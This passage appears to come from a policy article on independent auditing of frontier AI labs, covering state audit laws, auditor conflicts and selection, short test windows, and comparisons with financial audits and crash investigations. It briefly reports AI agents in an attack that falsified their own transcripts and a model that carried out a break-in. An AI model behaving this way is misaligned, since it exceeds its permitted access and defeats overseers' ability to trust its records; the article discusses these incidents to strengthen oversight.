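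Withheld models get less scrutiny from the public. Illinois and California require the report on a new model only when the company makes it available to others. For a model that only its own staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, the company sends the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months, and the public can't request that summary. The state is then an intermediary that doesn't see the full record. The Illinois auditor could fill part of this gap, because the framework must cover internal use.

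Employees could tell the auditor where to look, but the Illinois act gives them little protection for doing so. It prohibits retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to the auditor. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about contact with METR, so adding auditors to the list would be an obvious improvement.

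A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's 3% maximum would be $300 million.

### California's rules for the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether a candidate has enough technical expertise and is free from the assessed company's control. A designated organisation may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

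Companies might still want such an audit because of lawsuits. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives a careful company a reason to pay for an audit, but it may also tempt a less careful company to look for the easiest auditor on the list.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work and from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. A person who had a relevant job at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's ban on auditors joining the company for 12 months after the audit, so an auditor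 can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. Readers of a redacted report need this information, but the law requires the auditor to give its own report only to the audited company. The auditor must also keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years. If an Illinois-style ban on copying applied to the same work, the auditor would find it hard to comply with both requirements.

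### What applies in December 2026, and what the accord adds

As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the five state laws whose main duties are in force, and it doesn't require an audit. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its first audits are due a year later. The EU's enforcement powers are in force. NPR reports that the AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, although companies that sign the accompanying code of practice make additional commitments.

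In the United States, the remaining arrangement is the White House accord of September 29. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the companies' safety practices. According to the Associated Press, the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

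The accord leaves the method open, so a company could satisfy it with six researchers working in its offices for four months, or with a consultant who reads a slide deck. The words "or evaluator" widen the choice, because somebody who tests one model for a few days is also an evaluator. But the pledge gives journalists and politicians something to hold the six companies to, and a company that hires nobody will have to explain why.

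### Who chooses and who pays

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face attack, and it refuses money from AI companies' employees. But NPR found that METR disclosed several ties to the companies in one of its reports. METR gets access to unreleased models and free computing, which gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It works from a research centre that also hosts some of their staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

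METR deserves credit for disclosing all this. Qualified people with no ties would be hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture's Faculty, has a more ordinary commercial conflict. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so its sales efforts could suffer if Faculty found that Claude was unsafe. According to NPR, neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, so Faculty may well do honest work, but readers should still know what each side stands to gain.

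The new laws might not prevent this arrangement. Illinois bars an audit if either party has "a financial interest" in the other, but doesn't define the phrase. A lawyer could argue that it means shares or loans rather than a sales partnership. California's AB 1405 is broader and covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, so Accenture would have to show that its work promoting Claude doesn't impair its independence. Both states allow reasonable payment for the audit itself.

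Neither state stops the company from choosing its auditor. To see why this matters, suppose a company has a serious problem that any one auditor would overlook with a probability of 30%. If someone else picks the auditor at random, the company has a 30% chance of a clean report. If the company can sound out three auditors first and hire the most lenient, the chance that at least one would overlook the problem is

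1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, or about 66%.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three auditors' blind spots are unrelated, but it shows that a company can buy a better result without bribing anyone. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent this kind of shopping. They also want cooling-off periods in both directions and a search for other ways to pay auditors.

There is good experimental evidence from a very different industry that such changes work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors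 at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Repeating an AI test also takes more judgement than measuring smoke again. Even so, collecting the money needn't be an obstacle to trying this with AI. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. The same levy could pay auditors chosen by the state, once there are enough qualified ones to choose from.

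### Four days to test Astra

Some evaluators have tried to improve their position by publishing the conditions they need. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Evaluators who use the standard answer a list of questions about the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest.

According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed that it reduced the scope of its GPT-6 Astra tests because OpenAI had agreed to only five, and that it ended up getting four. AISI had earlier written that it expected its standard set of tests to take one to two weeks and its most thorough tests to take several weeks. SecureBio had time for something closer to AISI's quickest, automated checks.

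The standard let readers see how much was missing, so they can discount a reassuring result accordingly, but it didn't get SecureBio more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Evaluators could remedy this by refusing work that falls too far short of the standard. But an evaluator who refuses loses access, and the company can hire someone less demanding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A published standard would have more effect if evaluators adopted its minimum together, or if a law referred to it.

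### What financial auditors got wrong

The closest model for AI auditing is the audit of company accounts. An accountant reads confidential records and publishes an opinion, and investors rely on it without seeing the records themselves. A publicly traded company can replace accountants it disagrees with, but it must still have an audit.

The system has failed badly at times. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. Accenture's position at Anthropic resembles the one that worried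 Congress, although nobody has accused Faculty of overlooking anything.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors' work. In 2023 its inspectors concluded that in nearly half of the audits they reviewed, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The accounts weren't necessarily wrong, and the inspectors deliberately look at riskier audits, but without the inspections hardly anyone would have known that the evidence was lacking. AI auditing has no such body, though Brundage and colleagues propose one, a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. California's registry will accept complaints and can remove auditors, but the law doesn't require regular inspections.

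Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank in Singapore that supposedly held much of the money. An AI auditor often has no equivalent of the bank to ask, because the developer usually holds the only copy of the transcripts, training records and messages. If the developer doesn't own the data centre, the cloud provider's records of computing use may be the nearest substitute, and an auditor should get them directly from the provider where possible.

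Accountants also have detailed rules about what counts as revenue or a debt, but there are no comparable rules for deciding whether a 0.25% rate of password misuse is acceptable. An AI auditor who signed a one-line opinion like an accountant's would be claiming precision that the field doesn't have.

### What crash investigators can insist on

Air accident investigation is a better model for incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel companies to provide evidence. It lets the manufacturer and the airline contribute experts, who know the aircraft best, but the board writes the conclusions itself.

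The board's handling of cockpit recordings is a good example of how an intermediary can work. The law forbids the board to publish the recording, which may contain a crew's last words, but requires it to publish whatever parts of the transcript it decides are relevant to the accident. The airline has no say in that decision. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI limited the number of verbatim snippets from the agents' reasoning.

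The investigator also has the power to exclude. In 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation into a panel that had blown off a 737 Max, after Boeing gave reporters non-public details of the investigation. At AI companies, by contrast, the investigators risk being shut out.

Parts of the air-crash investigation approach don't transfer to AI. An airliner crash is obvious, whereas Anthropic took months to discover a break-in by one of its models. Aircraft carry standard recorders built to survive a crash, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack learned to falsify their own transcripts. Crash investigations often take a year or more, which is acceptable for an aircraft that will fly for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced the model under investigation several times by then.

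Crash investigators also start work only after an incident. They don't decide whether a new aircraft may fly, so their example is little help in checking a release decision before anything has gone wrong.

### Voluntary agreements or legal duties

Speed is the strongest argument for voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of the Hugging Face investigation eight days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The Illinois audits and the California registry will start even later, and lawmakers can't know what the audits and registry will need to cover by then.

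Auditing expertise is also scarce, so if every large developer suddenly needs an annual audit, general consultancies may fill the gap with checklists. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and a legal duty to be audited makes this more likely because some companies will want only the certificate. Security is another concern, because every additional person who can read about a weakness may leak it. A company that chooses its own auditors can keep the group small and vet its members.

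These are good reasons for the law to leave testing methods to specialists, but not to let a company decide whether anyone tests at all or end the work when it dislikes the findings. Companies could leave METR's early 2026 pilot without the public finding out, and SecureBio had to accept four days. Better methods wouldn't have solved either problem, because both came from the companies' control over access.

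The security argument is also weaker than it looks. A law can require vetting and on-site reading, as Illinois allows, and still give the auditor the right to see everything relevant. Companies can't skip financial audits just because the auditors will see secrets that could move share prices.

More laws are probably coming in the United States. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Members of both parties introduced a federal bill in July. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, argues in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

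A federal law could replace some of the state rules. Illinois will let companies follow designated federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules require independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. A voluntary pledge like the White House accord doesn't seem to meet that condition.

If lawmakers can add only a few provisions, they should start with a complete, unredacted audit report for a regulator and a right for the auditor to tell the public when a redaction matters. They could add both without settling how to test a model. As soon as there are enough competent auditors, companies should stop choosing their own. Until then, a state that assigned auditors at random might send a company an independent auditor who lacks the skill to interpret the transcripts.
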